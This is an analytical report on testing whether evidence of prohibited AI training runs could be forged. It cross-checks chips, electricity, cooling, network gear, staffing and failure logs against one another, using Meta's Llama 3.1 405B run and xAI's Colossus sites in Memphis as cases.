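# Physical consistency among chips, power, cooling and staffing as a test for forged evidence of AI training

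## What a large training run needs in the physical world

Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap the amount of computation anyone may use to train an AI model. During training, software runs text through the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, and corrects them to improve the output. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users. Both happen in data centres on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. The drafts measure a training run by its total FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

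Suppose one of these agreements is in force and a state accuses another of training a model above the limit. Its evidence might include chip purchase records, satellite photographs, electricity data, a leaked training log or an engineer's testimony. Other governments must judge whether this evidence is genuine, possibly without entering the building. The danger here is that the accuser has invented a run, or made a small lawful run look like a large prohibited one, whereas most of the literature on verification deals with states that hide real runs.

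The claim under test is that forged evidence of a training run is hard to keep consistent. A real run uses chips, power, cooling, network equipment and labour in related amounts. Each leaves its own kind of evidence, or channel, so a forger who fabricates one channel while the others show what is really there should produce a contradiction. The usefulness of this test depends on how closely the quantities are related and on which forgery fails first when someone compares them. If two genuine channels can differ by a factor of three (their tolerance), a forger can double a number in one without the comparison revealing it.

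Two papers propose similar checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting the energy that reaches a data centre into an approximate number of FLOP. It points to economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected exaggeration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2025) lists "power accounting", which estimates a site's power draw from the type and number of its chips and compares the estimate with the actual draw. Both proposals look for undeclared chips, which would make a site use more electricity than its declared chips can explain. In a forged accusation, the mismatch would be reversed, with more alleged chips than the electricity could power.

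*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, four of which give a size at which training runs would be prohibited: 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. The strictest proposal would also require monitoring for runs of 10^22 FLOP or more.

### From FLOP to accelerators

The first link in the chain needs no hardware at all. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and data centres, estimates the size of a run for today's language models as

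Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word. The factor of six is the number of FLOP per parameter for each token. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters, takes another four.

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and a training set of 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for this model. Using the total parameter count instead, by mistake or on purpose, gives 7.2 × 10^25, about 21 times as much. Beam would then seem to exceed the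 10^25 limit as well as the 10^24 one, and an accusation based on that result would use only figures from the developer's own report.

The formula also leaves out the computation developers use after the passes over the training text, which is now substantial. After that stage, Reflection AI ran four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, on 10,500 accelerators. The token count does not cover those roughly 7 million accelerator-hours. An honest developer may therefore own far more hardware than its published parameters and tokens require, so a surplus of chips is weak evidence of anything.

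The next link turns FLOP into machines:

Accelerators = FLOP / (rated speed × utilisation × running time)

Rated speed, on the right, can be read off a data sheet, but it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. For a rack of 72 accelerators of its GB200 generation, Nvidia lists 360 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10^15 per accelerator. The 4-bit figure is double that. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives 2.5 × 10^15 for the same accelerator in 16-bit arithmetic, after halving Nvidia's advertised number because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic and that ordinary training does not use. The chip's advertised 4-bit speed with sparsity is eight times its 16-bit speed without it.

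Chip counts can also be ambiguous. Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a module with two accelerators, but Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean 50,000 single accelerators when they say 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips. To compare sites with different hardware, Epoch converts everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (an earlier accelerator) with the same total 8-bit speed. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second without sparsity, and one GB200 accelerator counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents.

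Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%, but some honest reports give lower values. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a much smaller model, records an average of 21% during the main training stage, with a best stretch of 31%, and about 8% in a later stage. Its figures for the main stage are consistent with each other, since 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's older A100 at 21% of rated speed come to the 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP it reports.

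Running time is the least constrained term, because an accuser can choose it. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 58 GB200 accelerators, which fit in a single rack. A run of 10^27 FLOP over the same period needs about 58,000. Halving the time doubles both numbers. An accuser who knows only how many chips a site holds can claim almost any amount of compute by assuming a longer run, unless a second source of evidence, such as the date the building first drew power, fixes the start date.

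### From accelerators to megawatts

Here the relations tighten. IT power is the electricity drawn by servers, network and storage. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. For its data-centre estimates Epoch AI uses

IT power = accelerators × server power per accelerator × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

For GB200 systems, Epoch AI calculates the power a site needs by multiplying the chips' power by three factors. The first, 1.53, accounts for the rest of the server. The second, 1.14, accounts for IT equipment outside the servers, mainly network switches and management machines. The third, 1.4, is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Together they make 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44, so each watt of chip power requires 2.44 watts at the site.

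SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts the power of a 72-accelerator system at 132 kW, or 1.83 kW per accelerator at the server level. Dividing by 1.53, the ratio of server power to chip power, gives 1.2 kW for the chip.

| Level | Factor | Power for one GB200 accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | | 1,200 W |
| With its share of the server | × 1.53 | 1,836 W |
| With its share of all IT equipment | × 1.14 | 2,093 W |
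| With its share of the whole site | × 1.4 | 2,930 W |

The third line agrees well with Nvidia's reference design (2025), a blueprint for buyers that specifies 1.2 MW for each unit of 576 accelerators, or 2,083 W per accelerator. The match is only limited confirmation, because Epoch took its figure of 1.14 from the same blueprint.

The last factor varies the most. Epoch AI averaged two published values, 1.44 and 1.35, to get 1.4, but its default for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, is 1.2. With 1.2, the site needs about 2,510 W per accelerator, so two honest analysts' estimates can differ by 17% because of this choice alone. The server factor also depends on the hardware. Epoch AI uses 1.82 for H100 servers, and applying that to a GB200 site would overestimate its power needs by 19%. These errors are much smaller than those in the step from FLOP to chips, which ran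 to factors of two, eight or twenty.

By the same arithmetic, the 58,000 accelerators of the 10^27 run would need a site of about 170 MW, and the 58 accelerators of the 10^24 run would need 0.17 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that a 100 kW load would be one among millions from mid-size commercial customers. They estimate that satellites can reliably identify data centres from around 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but note that this figure rests on a single open analysis. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could complete about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. An accusation under either of the two stricter limits could therefore concern a building that nobody can recognise from orbit, and any inconsistencies in the accusation would have to be found in meter readings and paperwork.

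### Capacity and use

Every figure in the table describes capacity, meaning the power the equipment could draw if all of it ran at full load. Actual draw can be lower, and a dossier that presents one as the other can mislead even if every number in it is correct.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, measured the power draw of eight-H100 servers, which Nvidia rates at 10.2 kW each. Even heavy training drew on average no more than 76% of that, or about 7.8 kW. Estimates based on the rating were off by 27–37%, while a model fitted to the servers' actual computing load was off by about 11%. Momentary peaks come closer to the rating. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite one experiment in which the same type of server peaked at 8.4 kW, and a study of cloud data centres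 in which training peaks left only about 3% of headroom. A meter on a busy training server might therefore show anything from three quarters of the rating to nearly all of it, depending on whether it reports averages or peaks.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is usually an average, calculated by dividing the energy a facility uses over some period by the energy its IT equipment uses. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Peak PUE is higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. The average is the right value for estimating an annual electricity bill, while the size of a substation depends on the peak.

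A site's electricity use sets an upper limit on the FLOP it can have performed, but reveals little about how much of that computation went into training one model. The same machines also run inference, and power draw doesn't always track useful work. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) expects power to rise linearly with utilisation only while arithmetic is the bottleneck. A chip waiting on memory can stay busy and keep drawing power while doing less useful work. Changes in power draw over time may help identify training, since it makes the load from thousands of accelerators rise and fall together. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), list power draw as a possible way to tell development from deployment.

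The ceiling is still useful, and it is firmer for energy than for power. Combining the formulas gives

Site energy = FLOP × site power per accelerator / (rated speed × utilisation)

Under the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses at most about 4 GWh, whether it lasts one month or ten. If an accuser claims a longer run to make a small site look sufficient, the electricity bill must still show the same total. A record of energy use in megawatt-hours is therefore a better test of the claim than a power figure in megawatts.

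### Heat, switches and people

Some of these relations are laws of nature, while others only reflect how people tend to build. The tightest is between electricity and heat. A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so nearly all the electrical energy that IT equipment consumes ends up as heat, according to a conference paper from ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency council. A site that draws 50 MW must continuously remove about 50 MW of heat or shut down. No design choice or trade secret changes that, and it applies to Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

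Sites differ in how they release their heat. Most large ones use chillers, fans or cooling towers outside the building, and analysts can estimate the site's power from that equipment, with a margin of error. But Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide the heat, including building underground and pumping it into a large body of water. Missing cooling equipment therefore counts against an accusation only once someone has ruled out these methods. If the site looks too cool, the accuser will naturally say that the accused has concealed the heat, and investigators must then check the hydrology or the ground plan to see whether that is possible.

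Network equipment grows with the number of accelerators because a training run spreads one calculation across all of them and they must exchange results constantly. In Nvidia's blueprint, the network that links the racks has 130 switches for 1,152 accelerators and 1,040 for 9,216, or about one switch for every nine accelerators in both cases. Purchase records for switches could therefore provide a loose check on purchase records for chips. The check is loose because the ratio comes from one vendor's design, which lets every accelerator communicate at full speed, and a buyer in a hurry or under sanctions might settle for a slower network. Baker and colleagues make the wider point that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents may reveal a site. The same documents could also show that an alleged site received only chips.

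Staffing, unlike power and cooling, depends on the building and hardly on the computing inside it. JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, heard from data-centre representatives that a typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them on contract. A brief from George Mason University (2026) gives the same figure and adds that construction, which employs far more people, lasts 12 to 18 months. If an operator replaces the racks in a hall with ones that draw twice the power, the heat doubles, but the same technicians can still maintain the hall. Investigators therefore can't tell a 50 MW site from a 100 MW one by headcount, and a forged payroll would contradict the other evidence only if its numbers were absurd.

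People are more useful as witnesses than as a headcount. A technician who installed the chillers, for example, knows how many there are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft with the 10^24 limit, notes that building and running a data centre involves researchers, operators, air-conditioning technicians, hardware vendors and many others, and proposes interviews to validate other intelligence.

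## Llama 3.1 405B: the record a genuine run leaves

Meta released the language model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and described its training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The hardware is now dated. The run used at most 16,384 H100s, while *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta on 98,000 accelerators. But developers seldom publish as much about a large run as Meta did about this one: the number of training tokens, the total FLOP, the speed of each chip, the network layout, and the causes of all unexpected stops over 54 days. Nobody disputes that the run took place, so any inconsistencies among these figures show how much genuine evidence can disagree.

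### FLOP against accelerator-hours

The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25. On 16,384 accelerators, each performed 400 × 10^12 useful FLOP per second. That is about 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which Nvidia puts at 989 × 10^12 (Meta reports 41%). Utilisation was 43% on 8,192 accelerators and 38% in a late stage that used very long texts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached 55% on 12,288 accelerators with a smaller model, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

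At 400 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip, the run needs 26.3 million accelerator-hours, or 67 days on all 16,384 chips. Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million hours, or 78 days. Downtime explains only part of the difference, since Meta says that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, and 26.3 million is only 85% of 30.84 million. An investigator who stopped here would conclude that Meta's figures contradict each other.

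The likely explanation is that the rule of six leaves out the FLOP for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. In a published benchmark for the same model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per 8,192-token sequence, which comes to 4.13 × 10^25 for the whole training set. If Meta's measured speed also includes attention, the run would take 28.7 million GPU-hours, which is 93% of the model card's figure and fits the stated downtime.

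The number of training steps also fits. The software updates the model once per batch of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a batch size of 8 million tokens for most of the first 2.87 trillion tokens and 16 million after that, which makes about 1.15 million steps. Meta had planned its learning rate, which scales the size of each update, over 1.2 million steps. Someone who forged a log with a different FLOP total would have to change the batch size, the schedule or the time per step to match.

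However, some agreement between figures is not evidence of a genuine run. The model card also lists greenhouse gas emissions for three Llama models. If each chip draws its rated 700 W, all three figures come to about 410 tonnes per GWh, because Meta calculated emissions from rated power and accelerator-hours. A forger could calculate matching emissions from invented hours.

### Errors in honest accounts

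Press coverage of the run contains the kind of contradictions this test is meant to find. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reported 54 days of training and 39.3 million accelerator-hours, but 16,384 accelerators can supply at most 21.2 million accelerator-hours in 54 days. The 39.3 million is the total for three models, and the 54 days were a window within a longer run. The same article estimates the electricity used at a little over 11 GWh. Spread over 39.3 million accelerator-hours, that would mean about 280 W per accelerator, while the chip is rated at 700 W.

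Meta's own table of interruptions contains an error. It lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 148 of 419 interruptions and gives the share as 30.1%, when it should be 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, so the mistake is in the percentage. It carried over into Meta's total for all GPU problems, which should be 64% instead of 58.7%, and Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* repeated the 30.1%. If a dossier contained errors like these, its critics would surely point to them as signs of fabrication. Investigators therefore have to trace a contradiction to the document where it began before drawing conclusions from it.

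### Rated and measured power

The 16,384 chips sat in 2,048 servers of eight chips each. At their rated power, these servers would draw 20.9 MW, excluding the central switches, storage and cooling. Servers draw less than their rated power during training. For the heaviest work, Newkirk and colleagues measured about the same average power per server whether they used one server or several, which gives some support for applying their averages to a much bigger run. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the peak in the table below, recorded on one server with its chips near full use.

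| Basis of the estimate | Per server of eight H100s | 2,048 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ratings alone, as on the model card | 5.6 kW | 11.5 MW |
| Highest measured average | 7.8 kW | 16.0 MW |
| Highest measured peak | 8.4 kW | 17.2 MW |
| Meta's later planning budget for H100 racks | 8.9 kW | 18.1 MW |
| Manufacturer's server rating | 10.2 kW | 20.9 MW |

The last figure is 31% above the measured average and 82% above the first, though every row has the same number of chips. At the measured average, the servers would have used about 30 GWh over the whole run.

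The planning budget comes from *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer Meta site with 83,000 GB200 accelerators. The gap there between the chips' rated power and the power they use is partly deliberate. In Meta's simulations, limiting each chip to 1,000 W instead of its rated 1,200 W reduced its performance by only 5% and left room in the power budget for more chips. Meta planned the site around 960 W per chip and raised the limit to 1,020 W after measuring the installed racks.

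An analyst who knew only that this site has 150 MW of IT power would estimate that it could run about 72,000 accelerators, using the 2,093 W per accelerator derived from the data sheet. Genuine purchase records for 83,000 would then look inflated by 16%. The site's power can also be stated in more than one way. Ardestani and colleagues describe the site as having 60 main switchboards. Meta used to plan for 2.5 MW of IT load on each, now plans for 2.7 MW, and gives their full rating as around 3 MW, so genuine documents could list the same site at 150, 162 or 180 MW.

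Meta's rack power supplies always report more power than an oscilloscope on the same cable, and more than the sensors in the panels that feed them. Meta corrects for this by taking the 70th percentile of the rack readings in each minute. In genuine raw data, the maximum rack readings should therefore add up to more than the panel reading. A forger who generated both from one spreadsheet would probably make them equal. An outsider needs the operator's sensor records to run this check, whereas the utility knows how much energy the whole site bought.

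### Interruptions

All the accelerators in an ordinary training run work in lockstep, so one broken chip can stop the entire job. The software then restarts the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in the 54-day window, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected ones, followed by GPU memory (72), software bugs (54), network switches and cables (35) and unplanned maintenance (32). Thirteen rarer causes account for the other 78.

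The run stopped unexpectedly once every three hours on average, or 4.7 times per 10,000 accelerator-days. At the same rate, 100,000 accelerators would stop every 30 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give rates from Meta of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a job on about 32,000 accelerators, and one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 accelerators.

| Run | Rate per 10,000 accelerator-days | Time between stops at 100,000 accelerators |
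|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 accelerators | 4.7 | 30 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 (assuming eight per server) | 2.9 | 50 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 | 8.0 | 18 minutes |

So one company's figures differ by a factor of 2.8. Some of the newest are higher than Llama's and some are lower, so there is no steady improvement to correct for. Outside estimates are in the same range. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate of less than half an hour, which counts only network links and assumes each lasts five years on average.

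Failure rates vary even more when other hardware is included. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100s. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on newly introduced accelerators. A genuine log from a new Chinese chip could show many times Llama's failure rate, and investigators have no good baseline to compare it with.

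The pattern of failures is harder to fake than their number. If the failures were independent, Llama's daily count would scatter around 7.8 with a standard deviation of 2.8, and a day without failures would occur about once in six years. A log with a failure exactly every three hours would be as odd as one with several days without failures. Real faults also recur on the same machines. On the 32,000-accelerator job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers. The mix of causes on that job also differed from Llama's. Faulty GPU computation fell to 7.4% of interruptions, while devices on the servers' internal connections rose from a negligible share to 18%. A forger who copied Llama's table into the log of a later run would therefore show the wrong mix of causes for that date.

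Recovery times must also be consistent with the failure rate and the share of time spent training. Llama's run lost less than 10% of its 54 days, so the 466 stops took at most 17 minutes each on average. Restarts take longer with more accelerators. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the network connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 accelerators and about 200 on 98,000, and that a full restart took up to ten minutes. With ten-minute restarts, a failure every 18 minutes leaves 44% of the time for training, and one every 50 minutes leaves 80%. An alleged log that combined 100,000 accelerators, ordinary restarts and Llama's 90% training time would therefore need an explanation. Meta's newer software avoids most of the loss by splitting the accelerators into groups, so that the others keep training while one restarts. A claim like LongCat-2.0's, of a run without rollbacks, is plausible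 if it means that the model never had to be reset after going off course, which Meta also reports for Llama. It is much less plausible if it means that no hardware failed.

Failure logs don't help expose forged records of small runs, because small runs have too few failures. A run of 10^24 FLOP could be completed in 100 days on 58 accelerators, and at Llama's failure rate it would be interrupted about three times. A forged log with three invented failures, or none, would look normal.

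### Weather and pulse

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures made the chips lower their clock speed. A forged log of a run at Llama's scale, where each step would last about six seconds, should therefore show steps lengthening by roughly a tenth of a second on warm afternoons. A forger who has read the paper can add a daily cycle. Matching the actual weather is more work, because a cold front or heatwave at the alleged site should also affect the step times on the right dates. Weather records are public, but the step times come from the operator or the dossier itself. The size of the effect at other sites is unknown, and a building with better temperature control might show none.

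The cooling equipment's power use provides a second trace of temperature. Ardestani and colleagues plotted the daily peak of cooling power on one switchboard over ten months of 2025. The peak rose in summer and, for short periods, exceeded the level Meta had planned for. This seasonal rise could also appear in a utility's monthly data, which an inspector could check without access to the building.

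Training also makes power draw rise and fall repeatedly. In each step the accelerators calculate separately and then exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, shows that a chip draws close to its rated power while calculating and can fall close to idle while waiting for the exchange. Thousands of chips do this together, from once a second or faster to once every few tens of seconds. In measurements from one large H100 job, most of the variation in power lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

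*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates the swing at the grid as 667 W per H100, dividing the difference between 700 W at full load and about 100 W at idle by a power-supply efficiency of 0.9. That is 11 MW for 16,384 GPUs and 67 MW for 100,000. Meta describes swings "on the order of tens of megawatts" when tens of thousands of GPUs pause or start together. The servers in the Llama run drew only about 16 MW in all, so Meta's description must be loose or refer to more than one job.

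An outsider has a real chance of recording such swings. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle per second. If the dossier contains a log, its step time should agree with the period of any oscillations that a separate party recorded on the grid.

The absence of a training pulse in a site's power trace proves little, because operators have good reasons to remove it. Power swings at the wrong frequency can damage generators. Choukse and colleagues test three ways to smooth them: software that gives waiting chips pointless arithmetic, firmware that enforces a minimum power draw on each chip, and batteries in the racks that fill the dips. In a simulation with the firmware minimum set at 90% of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. Meta uses the software method, which according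 to Ardestani and colleagues removed the training pulses completely at the scale of a whole site, with a performance loss of under 3%. An accuser can therefore explain a flat power trace by saying that the accused smoothed it. But if the smoothing was done with pointless arithmetic, that arithmetic also used electricity, so the alleged FLOP must fit into a smaller share of the site's energy.

Complete halts in training should be harder to hide than the pulse. When a job fails, its accelerators may sit idle for several minutes, and Choukse and colleagues consider batteries large enough to cover complete shutdowns and restarts too expensive to be worthwhile. They also note that utilities compare planned and actual power over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A forged log with hundreds of dated interruptions would therefore imply hundreds of drops in the site's power, which the grid operator could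 check for. The test works best if one job fills the site and restarts as a whole. With Meta's group-by-group recovery and 10 to 20 groups, one failure would remove only 5–10% of the load.

### Switches, optical links and repairs

The network for Llama left many purchase records. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that each rack held 16 accelerators and one switch. A second layer of switches joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 accelerators, and a third joined eight pods into a cluster of about 24,000. The run used two thirds of the cluster, or 16,384 accelerators, which required 1,024 switches in the racks alone.

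Each accelerator could send 400 gigabits per second over the network. Within a pod, the links leaving a rack could carry the full traffic of its accelerators, and Meta provided one seventh of that capacity between pods. If every link above the rack was optical and ran at 400 gigabits per second, the run used nearly 19,000 links and about 37,000 transceivers, the devices at each end that convert between electrical signals and light. Meta also lists 7,500 storage servers for Llama's training, compared with 2,048 servers with accelerators.

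These ratios depend on the design. By Ardestani and colleagues' figures, the newer GB200 site has 5.75 switches for every 72 accelerators, or one for every 12.5, while Nvidia's blueprint has one for every nine. The site's 6,600 switches would draw 12.8 MW, which agrees with the 8–9% of site power that Meta assigns to them. Each accelerator there also has two network cards with optics. Purchase records showing 83,000 accelerators and only a few hundred switches would be wrong under either design, but a difference of a third could come from the design alone. At the largest scale, the network is visible from outside, because clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably span several buildings, according to Salpekar and colleagues. Meta joins its buildings with a mesh of direct connections. However, the need for several buildings depends on their size, and someone could construct a larger one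 than Meta's.

Suppliers hold most of these records, so an investigator may be able to get them even if the accused denies access to the site. Suppliers also learn of some hardware failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. If the percentage refers to servers, a site of Llama's size would have 40 to 100 hardware failures a month, and an investigator could check a leaked log against the vendor's return records. The two would match only roughly, because many stops need no repair. In the studies that *Leto* cites, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, while restarting the training processes resolved 73% on a cluster of 256 GPUs.

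## Memphis: claimed megawatts against visible cooling and turbines

Most of the checks on Llama need figures that only Meta could supply. In Memphis, Tennessee, outsiders compared an owner's claims about two data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with equipment they could see from the air. Both sites belong to xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that his rocket company SpaceX acquired in February 2026. Neither case involved forged evidence. Musk overstated the size of Colossus 2, and at Colossus 1 residents and officials disagreed about how many gas turbines xAI was running and whether it needed a permit for them. But exaggerated claims and invented accusations share a weakness, because in both the alleged computing exceeds what the site can power and cool.

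### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a site's IT power from photographs of its cooling equipment. The analyst first identifies the type. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers, which cool water by evaporating some of it, have a few fans several metres across. Next the analyst counts the units and the fans on each, which works best if each pixel covers 30 cm of ground or less. A regression then predicts the capacity of one unit from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Epoch fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with separate versions for chillers and towers. The last step is

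IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The division is necessary because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

One of the few direct checks of the model comes from a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists it as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW under the industry convention that three gallons per minute make one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 W. The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, the convention assumes that the water cools by 10°F in the tower. The heat removed is proportional to that drop, and Google may run the towers with a larger or smaller one, so the check confirms only their nominal capacity.

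This is why Epoch AI warns that true capacity could be up to twice or as little as half the model's prediction, depending on the conditions under which the equipment runs. The model has been more accurate than that so far. Two estimates of cooling capacity were nearly perfect, and where Epoch had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch adjusted the model after seeing those reference values, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment. The range therefore describes how well the model fits sites Epoch already knew about, and the model may be less accurate for new ones. A safer figure is Epoch's estimate that 80% of its IT power values are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That is a reasonable tolerance for cooling evidence if investigators allow for the one honest estimate in five that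 will fall outside it.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. An accuser could make the same mistake in good faith and present an accurate count of fans as evidence of a huge site. The method also fails for Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

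### Colossus 2

The project began in March 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse. In the SemiAnalysis article *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site by 22 August and estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 accelerators. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 121 chillers on 8 September and also gives a capacity of 200 MW.

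SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its share offering published in 2026, reports that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had approximately 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power". Its agreement with the outsiders' estimate is the most convincing at Memphis, because they published theirs more than six months earlier. The agreement is partly luck, though. Dividing 200 MW by 110,000 gives 1.82 kW per accelerator, which covers the chip and its share of the server but leaves nothing for network switches and storage. If Ontiveros and colleagues had added the usual 14% for those, the same chillers would have supported only about 96,000 accelerators.

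SpaceX doesn't define "compute power". Epoch AI takes it to mean the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives a total IT power of 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW. SpaceX's figures for Colossus 1 support this reading. They list 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each. An H100's share of an eight-chip server rated at 10.2 kW is 1.275 kW, or about 1.45 kW with the other IT equipment included. On Epoch's reading, the first cluster needed about 20% more power than the chillers seemed able to support, well within the tolerance of a factor of 1.4.

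In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported the announcement on 18 January, along with his promise of 1.5 GW by April. Epoch AI replied on X the next day that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell accelerators (the generation that includes the GB200) at full power, even in winter, and would probably not reach 1 GW until May. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, quotes the post and puts the cooling capacity at 350 MW.

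Musk's figure was 2.9 times the estimated cooling capacity of 350 MW. Even if the model had underestimated the cooling by a factor of two, the largest error Epoch considers possible, the site could have removed only 700 MW of heat. Chillers work better in cold air, so an estimate for summer conditions would be too low for January, but the remark about winter rules out that explanation for the gap. At 2,093 W of IT power each, 350 MW is enough for about 167,000 of the 550,000 accelerators.

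The power supply points to the same conclusion. Cleanview, an energy-data company, reports that Colossus 2 has no utility power and gets all its electricity from gas turbines at a former power station across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines' capacity therefore limits the site's sustained load, though batteries can cover short peaks. Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue*, a February 2026 letter from the environmental law organisation, lists at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW. That leaves 354 MW for IT equipment at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 413 MW at 1.2. The estimate from the cooling was 350 MW. The two estimates are largely independent, since they rely on different machines in different states and Earthjustice counted the turbines for a planned lawsuit about air pollution.

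Epoch AI's own forecast was too optimistic. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which it published in November 2025, projected that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. Forecasts based on construction plans can evidently be months too early, even when the forecasters have good images of the site.

| Period | Cooling could support | Turbine capacity | Company's figure | IT power according to Epoch AI |
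|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | about 200 MW | 245 MW | 210 MW of servers | 239 MW |
| January and February 2026 | 350 MW | 495 MW | 1 GW (Musk) | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | | | 430 MW of servers | 490 MW |
| May and June 2026 | about 850 MW | about 1,300 MW | 830 MW of servers, partly a forecast | 946 MW |

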